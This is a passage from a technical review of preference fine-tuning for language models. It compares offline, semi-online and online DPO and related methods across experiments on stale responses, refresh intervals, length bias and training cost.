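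The gold model graded each policy on 2,048 prompts by comparing its answers with those of a fixed opponent, a policy trained online against the gold model. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and it peaked higher on all four datasets. Its advantage was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for Chat Arena and harmlessness.

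The offline arm lost even though it had the better labels. The gold model labelled its pairs and also graded the final policies, while the online arm relied on a proxy that matched the gold model on about 70% to 90% of its training pairs. Using gold labels was equivalent to rescoring the entire dataset with a perfect judge, so rescoring alone did not close the gap. Rescoring again during training would have changed nothing, because the gold model stayed the same. The experiment does not show how much rescoring helped, because no run used the original labels.

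The stored responses also resembled the starting model's own answers, because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned it on both responses from every pair in all four datasets before the experiment. They treat the relabelled datasets as roughly equivalent to pairs sampled from that model. Most of the mismatch therefore developed as the policy changed. A developer who reuses pairs written by unrelated models would probably start at a greater disadvantage.

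One objection to measuring with KL divergence is that optimization methods differ in how much divergence they need for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods for this reason. For example, choosing the best of 1,000 samples by proxy score produces a divergence of only about 6, while reinforcement learning needs far more to achieve as much. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward, which increases divergence without improving quality.

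This objection is weaker when both arms share a loss and a reference policy, although different training data could still make one of them drift more. It also doesn't explain the higher online peaks, since a peak is the best result at any divergence. The offline arm received extra tuning, which makes its lower peaks stronger evidence of a real gap. Online training needs additional compute to fit a proxy and generate text, and Tang and colleagues did not try to equalize compute between the two arms.

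### The same data in a different order

One possible explanation is that an online run trains on responses from a whole series of policies, which may cover good answers better than any fixed dataset. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair the online policy generated, with the proxy's label, and trained a new policy offline on the saved pairs.

When the new policy began from the same starting model and trained on the pairs in their original order, it reproduced the online run almost exactly. This required great care, because missing even one or two batches made the runs diverge sharply. The researchers then shuffled the pairs. The shuffled dataset had the same prompts, responses and labels as the online run, and therefore the same coverage, but the policy might now train on the online run's last responses at the start and its weaker early ones at the end.

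Training on shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to matching the online run, so coverage alone can't explain most of the gap. Theorems about exact optima can't explain the effect of shuffling either, because reordering the pairs doesn't move the minimum of their total loss. The effect must come from the path training takes towards that minimum.

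The researchers could shuffle the order somewhat without reducing quality, but further shuffling reduced it significantly. Slightly old responses were about as useful as fresh ones, which suggests that a developer can refresh them at intervals instead of at every update. Later trials on larger open models, including those by Lanchantin and colleagues, vary that interval directly.

### Excellent responses from a distant policy

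Offline training might also fail because the stored responses are mediocre. If so, a dataset of excellent responses should improve the results. To test this, Tang and colleagues had the policy from the end of the online run, after 4,000 updates, write both responses in every pair, and the gold model labelled them. With this dataset, neither outdated labels nor poor preferred responses could limit the offline policy.

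The result was worse than with the original responses. The offline policy improved slightly on the starting model, but its win rate stayed low even after 20,000 updates. Two responses from the same strong policy may be too similar for a model to learn much from them, so the researchers also paired responses from different stages of the online run to increase the contrast.

| Authors of the two responses | Outcome of offline training |
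|---|---|
| Roughly the starting model for both (the original relabelled pairs) | hard to beat |
| Starting model and the policy after 800 updates | similar to the original pairs overall, with the better choice varying by dataset |
| Policy after 800 updates and policy after 4,000 | worse than pairs that include the starting model, despite the contrast |
| Policy after 4,000 updates for both | only slightly better than the starting model |

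*How the source of the responses affected offline training when the gold model labelled every pair.*

In the useful datasets, at least one response in each pair came from the starting model or a model close to it. This fits the earlier example in which every pair compares A with B while the model nearly always writes C. Comparing two excellent summaries gives little information about the starting model's weaker summaries. If a pair includes one of those weaker summaries and it loses, training directly pushes the model away from writing it.

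These results separate two of the faults that old data can have, low quality and a mismatch with the learner's policy. The 4,000-update pairs contained responses much better than the learner's own but unlike anything it would write, and training on them still went badly. For these models, the mismatch mattered more than the quality of the responses.

The outcome also conflicts with theory. Suppose a policy $\mu$ writes the dataset, and let $P(y \succ \mu)$ be the chance that the judge prefers $y$ to a response from $\mu$. The exact solution to the IPO problem is

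$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{P(y\succ\mu\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Tang and colleagues interpret this as an improvement on $\mu$, and report that offline training fell far short of it. One can also derive a weaker prediction. Once online training has converged, the policy that generates the pairs is the same as the policy that results from training on them, so $\mu$ itself satisfies the formula. If online training converged within 4,000 updates, and the proxy agreed with the gold model, offline training on the final policy's pairs should at least have reproduced that policy.

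The formula assumes that $\mu$ gives every possible response some probability and that the dataset is large enough to reflect this. Real datasets contain only a few responses per prompt, and a strong policy almost never makes the starting model's typical mistakes. Tang and colleagues suggest that this lack of coverage caused the failure.

### Ranking answers and writing them

DPO and IPO train a policy to rank pairs correctly, in the hope that it will then write better answers. A policy ranks two responses by comparing their implicit rewards. If poor ranking were the only problem with offline policies, a better classifier might be enough to fix offline training.

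The proxies ranked pairs more accurately than policies of the same size. They were also more accurate on responses from the online run, though their accuracy declined as the policy moved away from the original data. But policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not reliably write better answers. On the fixed pairs, offline policies agreed with the gold model 60% to 70% of the time, while online policies agreed less than half the time yet wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. No policy, online or offline, could rank its own samples reliably better than chance.

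Tang and colleagues suggest that in online training, the policy never trains long enough on any one set of responses to classify it well, because each improvement changes the responses it writes. The policy still keeps shifting probability towards the better of the answers it is currently likely to give.

The preferred responses became less likely in every run, and the decline was steepest in offline training. Offline training still raised the margin between the two stored responses, but it shifted probability to responses that were not in the pairs. These experiments count against the simple picture in which training on old pairs moves a model towards their preferred answers.

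### A simpler loss and larger policies

Training on the rejected response may partly explain why offline training does worse. To test this, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the policy only on the preferred response in each pair. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets. On the third, Chat Arena, offline training matched it and did slightly better at high KL divergence.

Under this simpler loss, the shuffled data from the online run worked about as well as the online run itself. The order of the data therefore matters much more when training also makes rejected responses less likely. A policy that has stopped making a certain mistake gains little from further training against it, and any probability this training removes must shift to other responses. Imitating a good response remains useful whenever it appears in training. However, the researchers acknowledge that when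 both responses are poor, the policy learns to copy a poor one.

Tang and colleagues also repeated the comparison using policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, with the same proxy. Larger policies reached higher peaks at a similar KL divergence. On two of three datasets, the best runs on shuffled data came much closer to the best online runs as the policies grew. The gap between ordinary offline training and online training also narrowed, but more slowly. The researchers count this as evidence that larger models won't solve the problem. But the gap was still shrinking at the largest size they tested, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would disappear in a much larger model.

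Chat Arena was again an exception, with similar online and offline results for the 3-billion-parameter policies. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on the winning responses may be enough for this dataset. That would make sense if the chatbots that wrote the responses were much stronger than the policies.

### How far a gold model can stand in for people

A known true reward helps researchers isolate causes. In the shuffling experiment, for instance, the two runs shared every response and label, so only the order could explain why their results differed. With human judges, noise and disagreement could have hidden the effect, and grading so many checkpoints would have cost too much.

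But a gold model is only a model of what people prefer. Gao and colleagues note that their method leaves out the gap between the labels and what people actually want, such as when a labeller chooses an answer that merely looks right. They also caution that reward models tend to resemble one another. In the DeepMind experiments, the gold model and the proxy were both T5 models, so the proxy may have generalized to new responses much as the gold model did. A proxy trained on human labels might be less reliable on new responses, which would reduce the advantage of online training.

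Still, the advantage doesn't seem to depend on a simulated judge. Swamy and colleagues found it in a summarization experiment with human labels, even though they had tuned the offline runs heavily. It remained when they compared the policies on the training objective instead of using GPT-4o's judgments.

The DeepMind study has other limits. Like the theorems, it assumes a true judge that never changes. All of its tests used training prompts, so performance on new prompts is unknown. The T5 policies were well short of the best models even in 2024, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, and are further behind current ones.

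### Where the best responses lie

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) propose in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that how much fresh responses help on a task depends on how often the starting model already writes the best responses. Old data should be adequate if it writes them often. If it rarely does, training has to change the policy a lot, and samples collected early soon become unrepresentative of what the policy writes.

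The simplest test used a tiny model whose responses were strings of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. Each token had a known reward, and a response's reward was the average over its tokens. The starting model favoured tokens with low numbers. In one version, the reward peaked at token 20, close to what the model already wrote, and in the other it peaked at token 70. The researchers kept the total number of samples fixed and varied how often they drew new ones from the latest policy. Fresher samples led to better results in both versions, but older samples did much less harm when the peak was at token 20.

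The next experiments used language models with artificial preferences about length. The policies trained against a reward model that had learned these preferences, and the true reward was the length of the response.

- In *Min Length*, the shorter response always wins, so the ideal response is far shorter than what the starting model writes.
- In *Mode Length*, the response closer to the average length in the dataset wins, so the starting model is already near the ideal.
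- *Skew Length* has the same preference as Min Length, but 95% of the stored responses are cut to much shorter lengths, which makes them unlike the starting model's own.

Policies trained on fresher samples produced shorter responses in Min Length and Skew Length, and the benefit was greater in Skew Length. Freshness made almost no difference in Mode Length. The pattern held for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm; REINFORCE, a simpler one; and a method that imitates responses in proportion to their reward.

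Tajwar and colleagues also compared offline training on preference pairs with an on-policy version, in which a reward model ranked the current model's responses to form new pairs.

| Task | Offline result | On-policy result | Offline time | On-policy time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token task with the peak at 70 (higher reward is better) | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.7 hours | 0.12 hours |
| Min Length (shorter is better) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 hours | 0.4 hours |
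| Skew Length (shorter is better) | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.12 hours | 0.4 hours |

*Final results and time to convergence for DPO or IPO, from Tajwar and colleagues.*

In Min Length, training on fixed pairs reached the same solution as training on fresh ones but took three times as long. Offline training can therefore match the final result of online training even when the ideal response is far from the starting model. Generating new text can still save time overall if training then needs fewer updates.

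In Skew Length, offline training stopped early at a worse solution, although the dataset was full of very short responses. Similarly, in the DeepMind experiment with pairs from the final policy, the data contained many good responses, but the model did not learn to write them. However, the offline results in Skew Length varied widely, with a reported spread of 14.0 around the average of 11.8, so it is uncertain how much worse the offline solution was.

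Tajwar and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, using a gold reward model to label responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fresher samples again gave higher gold rewards. This test covered REINFORCE and reward-weighted imitation but not DPO, so the direct comparison between offline and on-policy DPO comes from the artificial tasks. The researchers expect real preferences to resemble Min Length more than Mode Length, because judges often favour responses much longer than a model usually writes, and Min Length also rewards a length far from the usual one.

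The experiments also distinguish using stale samples from reusing recent ones. In Min Length, PPO performed about as well with eight updates per batch as with one, because it limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed a lot since the policy generated them. A method that imitated the best of several samples improved with two updates per batch but got worse with too many. Without a correction like PPO's, repeated training on old samples pulls the policy back towards the version that generated them.

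DPO on fixed pairs can also move the policy towards the preferred responses, depending on the pairs and the model. On AlpacaFarm, DPO made both the preferred and the rejected responses less likely, much as in the DeepMind experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and the UltraFeedback dataset, it made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model and to pairs that differ more in content, since UltraFeedback can pair an answer from GPT-4 with one from the weaker GPT-3.5. Because the policy moves towards the preferred responses in that setting, it matters whether they are better than what the policy already writes.

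## Trials that refresh the responses at different rates

In the experiments with a simulated judge, slightly old responses worked about as well as fresh ones, and very old ones did worse. Later trials with open chat models measure how often a developer needs to refresh them. The methods in these trials all run the same loop:

1. Copy the current policy's weights into a generator.
2. Have the generator write several responses to each prompt in the next few batches.
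3. Have a judge score or compare them, and make a preference pair from a better and a worse one.
4. Train the policy on these pairs for $s$ updates, then go back to the first step.

| Method | When the generator writes new responses | Who labels them | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | once, before training | any judge, once | fixed |
| Iterative DPO | after each pass over the prompts | usually a reward model | often replaced by the latest policy |
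| Semi-online DPO | every $s$ updates | a reward model or answer checker | fixed, or replaced at each refresh |
| Online DPO | every update | a reward model or answer checker | fixed, or replaced at each refresh |
| Online AI feedback | every update | a language model that compares two responses | fixed at the SFT model |

*How the loops differ.*

Each of these loops labels a response soon after generating it and keeps that label for as long as the pair stays in use, as Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO does with its original pairs.

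Moving the reference policy changes how much DPO learns from a new pair. Just after an update, the reference is identical to the policy, so every pair starts with a gradient weight of one half. With a fixed reference, the policy may already favour the better response by a wide margin, so the pair has little effect. But a moving reference limits how far the policy moves only within each round, so the effect of the reward can multiply from round to round, as Kim and colleagues warn.

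### Llama 3.1 from offline to online

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied $s$ in two sets of experiments, both starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

In the first set, the model answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a pair. Two versions of GPT-4 then graded the trained models on AlpacaEval, which corrects for the length of answers, and on Arena-Hard.

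| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 55.0 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

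*Instruction following, from Lanchantin and colleagues. (The paper prints two of the column headings in the wrong order. The order here follows from another of its tables, which repeats some of the GPT-4o scores.)*

Every run used the same frozen reward model and fixed reference policy, so rescoring the offline pairs would have changed nothing. The 30-point AlpacaEval gap between offline and online DPO must therefore come from the responses.

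Refreshing the responses every 10 updates closed nearly all of that gap. But the same model scored only 43.0 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, much closer to offline DPO than to online DPO. Refreshing every five updates brought the Arena-Hard score within a point of online DPO's. The results support a short interval but don't establish exactly how long it can be.

Repetition may also have contributed to the offline model's weaker results. At 32 prompts per update, a run of 1,500 updates goes through the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. If the offline model saw the same pairs on each pass, it could have overfitted to them, although the researchers reduced this risk by picking the best checkpoint on held-out prompts. At $s=100$, which they found too unstable to use here, the model would have trained on each batch of responses for three passes.

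The second set of experiments used mathematics problems with known answers. A program checked the responses to each problem, and a random correct response was paired with a random incorrect one. Training skipped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
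| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

*Percentage of problems solved, from Lanchantin and colleagues. The standard errors are about 1 to 2 points on Math500, half a point on NuminaMath and 4 to 7 points on AMC23.*

Refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing at every update. Repetition is a smaller concern here because the training set had more than 250,000 problems, and 100 updates used only 6,400 of them. The checker's labels also can't become outdated, because a correct answer stays correct.

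But the mathematics runs also differed in their reference policy, which moved in the semi-online and online DPO runs and stayed fixed in the offline run, so old responses may not be the only cause of the offline deficit. When the researchers kept the reference fixed in online DPO, the model's responses sometimes collapsed to a very short length and its performance fell. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and the unstable runs shortened answers to an extreme.

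In both sets, the starting model wrote the offline responses, so any mismatch between them and the policy arose during training. The policy's typical answers may also have become better than the preferred responses. The experiments don't separate these two effects. They also don't cover public datasets with responses from unrelated models.

Fresh responses mainly improved the skills that were rewarded in training. Online training on WildChat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on WildChat and math together produced scores of 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than with WildChat alone.

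In mathematics, the policy's next-token choices also became much less varied during online and semi-online training. This could limit the value of later refreshes, because the judge has little to compare when the policy writes nearly the same response every time. Adding a loss term to preserve variety did not reliably solve the problem.

### Online AI feedback

The idea of labelling new responses at every update predates these trials. In early 2024, Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest model in a Google family, using the much larger PaLM 2-L as the judge. At each update, the policy generated two responses per prompt and the judge chose between them. The researchers gave the judge each pair in both orders and averaged its scores to cancel any preference for the response shown first.

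Human raters compared the result with offline DPO on stored pairs that carried human labels.

| Task | Online DPO better | Tie | Offline DPO better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpful dialogue | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmless dialogue | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

*Human judgments of online AI feedback against offline DPO, from Guo and colleagues.*

On the summaries, offline DPO improved at first and then dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates, while online DPO kept improving. The two methods used different responses and different judges, so the comparison does not isolate the value of fresh responses.

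Two further tests show how much the choice of judge mattered. In the first, Guo and colleagues replaced PaLM 2-L with smaller judges. With Gemini Pro grading the summaries, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time when PaLM 2-L was the judge, 47% with PaLM 2-S and 36% with PaLM 2-XS. Training on fresh responses labeled by a weak judge gave worse results than training on old responses labeled by humans.

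In the second test, a frozen reward model rather than PaLM 2-L labelled the fresh responses. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the policy trained on labels directly from PaLM 2-L. The reward model had learned from AI labels on stored responses, and Guo and colleagues suspect that it generalized poorly to the policy's later responses. A developer who regenerates responses but keeps an old reward model may therefore get only part of the benefit.

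They also varied the judge's instructions. The trained policy averaged about 120 tokens per response when the judge was told to prefer "helpful" responses, about 90 with "helpful and short", and about 40 with "helpful and very short". Human quality ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 out of 5, but all three stayed above the SFT model's 3.19.

A new instruction can thus redirect training without new human labels or a new reward model. But these runs also regenerated the responses, so as the policy's answers got shorter, the judge had shorter pairs to choose between. Relabelling stored pairs of about 120 tokens each under the same instruction would not have given the policy any 40-token answers to learn from. The test shows that a new instruction and new responses work in combination, but not how far the new instruction alone would have moved the policy.

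### How much lag online training tolerates

In strictly online training, the processors that update the model sit idle while the generator produces responses, and the generator sits idle during the update. Asynchronous training runs both at once, so the policy always learns from responses that an earlier version of it generated. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues measured how much of this lag training can tolerate in *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024).

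These trials used the Reddit summarization task and a gold reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, much as the DeepMind experiments did. Before each round of training, the policy generated enough responses for $N$ updates, so $N$ has the same meaning as $s$. The first update in a round was on-policy, and the last used responses that were $N-1$ updates old. Each run had 256 updates, so even at $N=64$ the policy generated new responses four times.

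For PPO, $N=1$ and $N=2$ gave similar results, and the win rate fell gradually as $N$ increased further. All the runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, but those with older responses ended at an earlier point on it. In this range, old responses slowed training without worsening the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. By contrast, the fully offline runs of Tang and colleagues peaked at a lower quality.

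Online DPO tolerated old responses best. PPO did best with completely fresh responses but lost much of its advantage as they aged, and at $N=64$ only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. Old responses also did less harm to larger policies. With 410 million parameters, the runs at $N=16$ and $N=32$ ended far from the best result, while with 2.8 billion even the run at $N=64$ came close. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

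One reason for the difference may be how policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO correct for old samples. They multiply the update from each response, or from each token in it, by an importance weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote it. As the two policies drift apart, a few responses can get enormous weights. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, found that a fall in the effective sample size reliably predicts the resulting instability. The usual formula for this quantity is $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If 99 responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, a batch of 100 is worth only about four equally weighted responses. Their remedy lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and subtracts a baseline chosen to reduce the noise. With it, training remained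 stable on responses 128 updates old.

DPO has no such importance weight. The factor on each pair's update always lies between 0 and 1, so one old pair can't dominate a batch. This can't be the whole explanation, because Noukhovitch and colleagues also tested imitation of the better of two responses, which has no importance weights either, and its results got worse as the data got older. They suggest that the contrast between a preferred and a rejected response makes online DPO more robust.

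They then ran truly asynchronous training with a lag of one update.

| Task and model | Result without lag | Result with lag | Time without lag | Time with lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat, Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% win rate | 57.2% win rate | 230 | 142 |
| School mathematics, Rho 1B | 52.2% correct | 52.6% correct | 218 minutes | 129 minutes |

*Online DPO with and without a one-update lag, from Noukhovitch and colleagues. The paper gives no unit for the chat model's times.*

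A small lag cut the time by about 40% in both cases, with no measurable loss in quality. Using each batch for two or three updates improved the smaller models more per generated response, but the policy drifted further from the reference model.

Accepting some lag has become more attractive as models write longer answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that one long answer can hold up a whole batch in synchronous training of reasoning models, and that tolerating lag would also make training easier to spread over several data centres. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* describes a method designed for off-policy responses. The method trained at least four times faster than strong baselines, including online DPO, and kept its accuracy as the lag increased. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), an off-policy method matched or beat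 GRPO on competition mathematics and code while reusing earlier samples.

*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) removes the lag but keeps most of the speed. It overlaps generation and training while keeping every response strictly on-policy, and it greatly increases throughput with similar results.

Most of this newer work concerns tasks with checkable answers, and in all of it the old responses came from recent versions of the same model. It is evidence that a model can learn from responses its own recent versions wrote, but it provides little evidence about learning from a dataset that other models wrote years ago.

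### Responses from another model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) directly tested responses from another model. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 responses and a fixed reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the response closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one, following earlier work that found this better than rejecting the lowest-scoring response.

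The researchers trained on each language separately in one version and on all seven together in the other. DPO on the model's own responses improved its average benchmark score in 10 of these 14 settings. They then repeated the procedure with responses from aya-3B, a smaller multilingual model, and kept everything else the same. With those responses, the largest gain was 1.7 points, and many scores stayed flat or fell slightly.

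| Language | EuroLLM's own responses | aya's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Dutch | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| English | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| French | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| German | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| Italian | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Spanish | +0.9 | +0.3 |

*Change in EuroLLM-9B's benchmark score after DPO on all seven languages together, from Zhang, Basirat and Elliott.*

The model's own responses were better in five languages, by 0.6 or 0.7 points each, and worse in the other two. The averages are +0.4 and +0.2, so the advantage in these runs is small. It was much larger in one single-language run, where Italian gained 3.6 points with the model's own responses and lost 0.5 with aya's.

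Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that it matters whether the model wrote the responses itself, but not how good they are. Their test can't establish this, because aya is a third of EuroLLM's size and probably also writes worse answers. They report training EuroLLM on aya's responses but not the reverse, which would have shown what happens when the outside responses are likely to be better.

The same experiment suggests that DPO pulls a model towards poor stored answers much less than imitation does. Fine-tuning EuroLLM on only the best of aya's responses in all seven languages lowered its scores by 3.4 to 10.3 points. In the seven-language runs, DPO on pairs from the same source never lowered them by more than 0.7 points. The comparison is uneven because the learning rate for imitation was 40 times higher, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that DPO simply copies the preferred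 response.

They also compared fixed responses from the starting model with fully online DPO on the Danish tasks. Training on the fixed responses raised scores by about 0.6 points, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases. But they chose from 16 responses per prompt in the online run instead of 64, and they call the result only suggestive. Training also made just one pass over the data and adjusted a small set of added weights, so the fixed responses had little time to become outdated.

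### Longer answers and automatic judges

Some of the benefit that these trials attribute to fresh responses may come from longer answers. A policy trained online can keep learning what its judge rewards, and many judges reward length. In Meta's WildChat runs, responses grew longer throughout online and semi-online training because Athene-RM-8B scored longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues divided the reward by length when they chose a checkpoint, and AlpacaEval applied its own length correction. These corrections reduce the bias but may not remove it.

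Guo and colleagues had the same problem, since online AI feedback also produced longer answers. They grouped the summaries by length and compared human quality ratings within each group. Online DPO was still rated higher, so length alone can't explain its advantage on that task.

Most of the final grades also come from language models, and changing the grader can change the result. With one judge, aya-3B trained on its own responses beat the original aya in all seven languages. With a second judge, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott found that it led in four, tied in Italian and trailed in Danish and English. Meta's mathematics results are less open to this objection because a program checks the answers. In those results, offline training trailed by about 5 points on Math500.

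No policy in these trials had more than 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that larger policies tolerate older responses, which suggests that a big model might need fewer refreshes, but they tested this only up to 2.8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues, however, point out that judges find it harder to tell good responses apart, so fresh pairs from a strong model may have noisier labels.

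### What refreshing costs

For each refresh, the policy must generate several responses to every prompt, and a judge must evaluate them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), measured this computation and proposed DOTA, a method that requires less of it. They trained Llama-3-8B with iterative DPO for three rounds, replacing the reference policy after each round.

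| Method | Prompts that receive new responses | Prompts used in training | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Objective tests | Open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refresh | 100% | 100% | 19.8 | 42.4 | 62.0 |
| Less-is-More | 100% | 30% | 11.3 | 41.6 | 60.0 |
| Random selection | 30% | 30% | 5.8 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| DOTA | 30% | 30% | 6.0 | 42.8 | 61.9 |

*Cost and average scores for Llama-3-8B, from Zhang, Wang and colleagues. An exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations.*

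DOTA scored about the same as a full refresh while using less than a third of the computation. It uses less because it refreshes only 30% of the prompts in each round, so selecting the same share at random takes just as little computation. DOTA's contribution is choosing prompts that keep the quality up. Less-is-More, an earlier method, saves less computation because it generates responses to every prompt before selecting which to use.

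To choose prompts, DOTA first groups similar ones together and generates responses for a few from each group. It then scores each resulting pair by

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

which is high when the policy finds the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. Groups with high average scores get more of the next responses, and a bonus for rarely visited groups keeps the selection varied.

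The paper presents this score as an estimate of how much a pair would change the model. The derivation shows that DPO gives all pairs nearly equal weight when the policy is close to the reference, but the score doesn't determine the size of the remaining gradient, so the evidence for using the score comes from the experiments. The score also depends on length. A long text has a lower probability than a short one, so the method will tend to select prompts where the judge preferred the longer answer.

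The figures also allow a rough estimate of how much compute refreshing uses. If Less-is-More generates the full set of responses but trains on only 30% of it, generating and scoring responses must account for a little over a third of the 19.8 exaFLOPs, and training for the rest. Generating the responses once instead of three times would then save about a quarter of the total. Zhang, Wang and colleagues didn't include an offline run that did this, so their results don't show how much quality would drop.

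Generation takes longer than its operation count suggests, because a model writes one token at a time, which uses processors inefficiently. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that one specialized program generated text 12 times faster than a standard training library with a model of 7 billion parameters. Semi-online training also saves time, because the generator can write all the responses for the next $s$ updates in parallel. Meta's runs used 8 processors for generation and scoring and 32 for training.

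Judging responses can cost more than generating them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded research plans written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and could reason for up to 32,000 tokens before giving a score. The paper treats training directly on these scores as a benchmark for the best possible result, but too expensive for practical use. Human judges are slower still. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 updates, or 256,000 samples, before the model's behaviour visibly changed, far more than a single user could label.

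## When the old preferred response is worse than the model's own answer

A developer who can't keep generating new responses may turn to a public dataset, whose preferred responses are often older than the model. UltraFeedback, a popular choice, contains answers from many models to the same prompts. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to use it to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, they report that about 80% of the dataset's preferred responses came from models ranked below Llama on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. They reasoned that if the preferred responses typically deserve 8 out of 10 and the model's own answers deserve 9, training the model to make the preferred responses more likely could make it worse.

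The 80% figure describes the models that wrote the responses, not the responses themselves. A preferred response was chosen over at least one other answer to the same prompt, so it may be better than the average response from the model that wrote it. The share of preferred responses that Llama would outdo is probably below 80%, but still large enough to matter.

### Which way the probabilities move

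Because the DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, training can reach the same loss in several ways.

| Change in log-probability of preferred response | Change in log-probability of rejected response | DPO loss (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 0.31 |
| +15 | +5 | 0.31 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.31 |
| −5 | −15 | 0.31 |

*Four outcomes that DPO treats as equally good.*

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed training as if it could adjust each response separately. In this setting, a gradient step makes a response more likely if it wins more often in the dataset than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. A response that appears in only one pair and wins has a win rate of 100%, while its predicted win rate starts at 50% and never quite reaches 100%.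 Training should therefore keep making that response more likely, whether or not the model could write a better one.

In real training runs, as in the DeepMind experiments, preferred responses often become less likely instead, because a network can't adjust each response separately. When Kim, Bai and colleagues trained on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, and so did another response with a similar meaning. When they trained on a whole dataset, updates for different pairs interfered with one another and many preferred responses became less likely.

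The same thing can happen within one pair. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l$$

The preferred response's log-probability falls when its gradient and the rejected response's gradient, $g_l$, point in similar directions and $g_l$ is much longer. If they point in exactly the same direction with lengths 1 and 2, the preferred response loses 1 unit of log-probability and the rejected one loses 2, so the margin still grows. When the preferred response is worse than the model's own answer, this fall may even be desirable, provided that the probability goes to better answers.

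### Choosing the direction in advance

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed that the developer should decide the direction. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the two responses. Their method, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), has two main versions:

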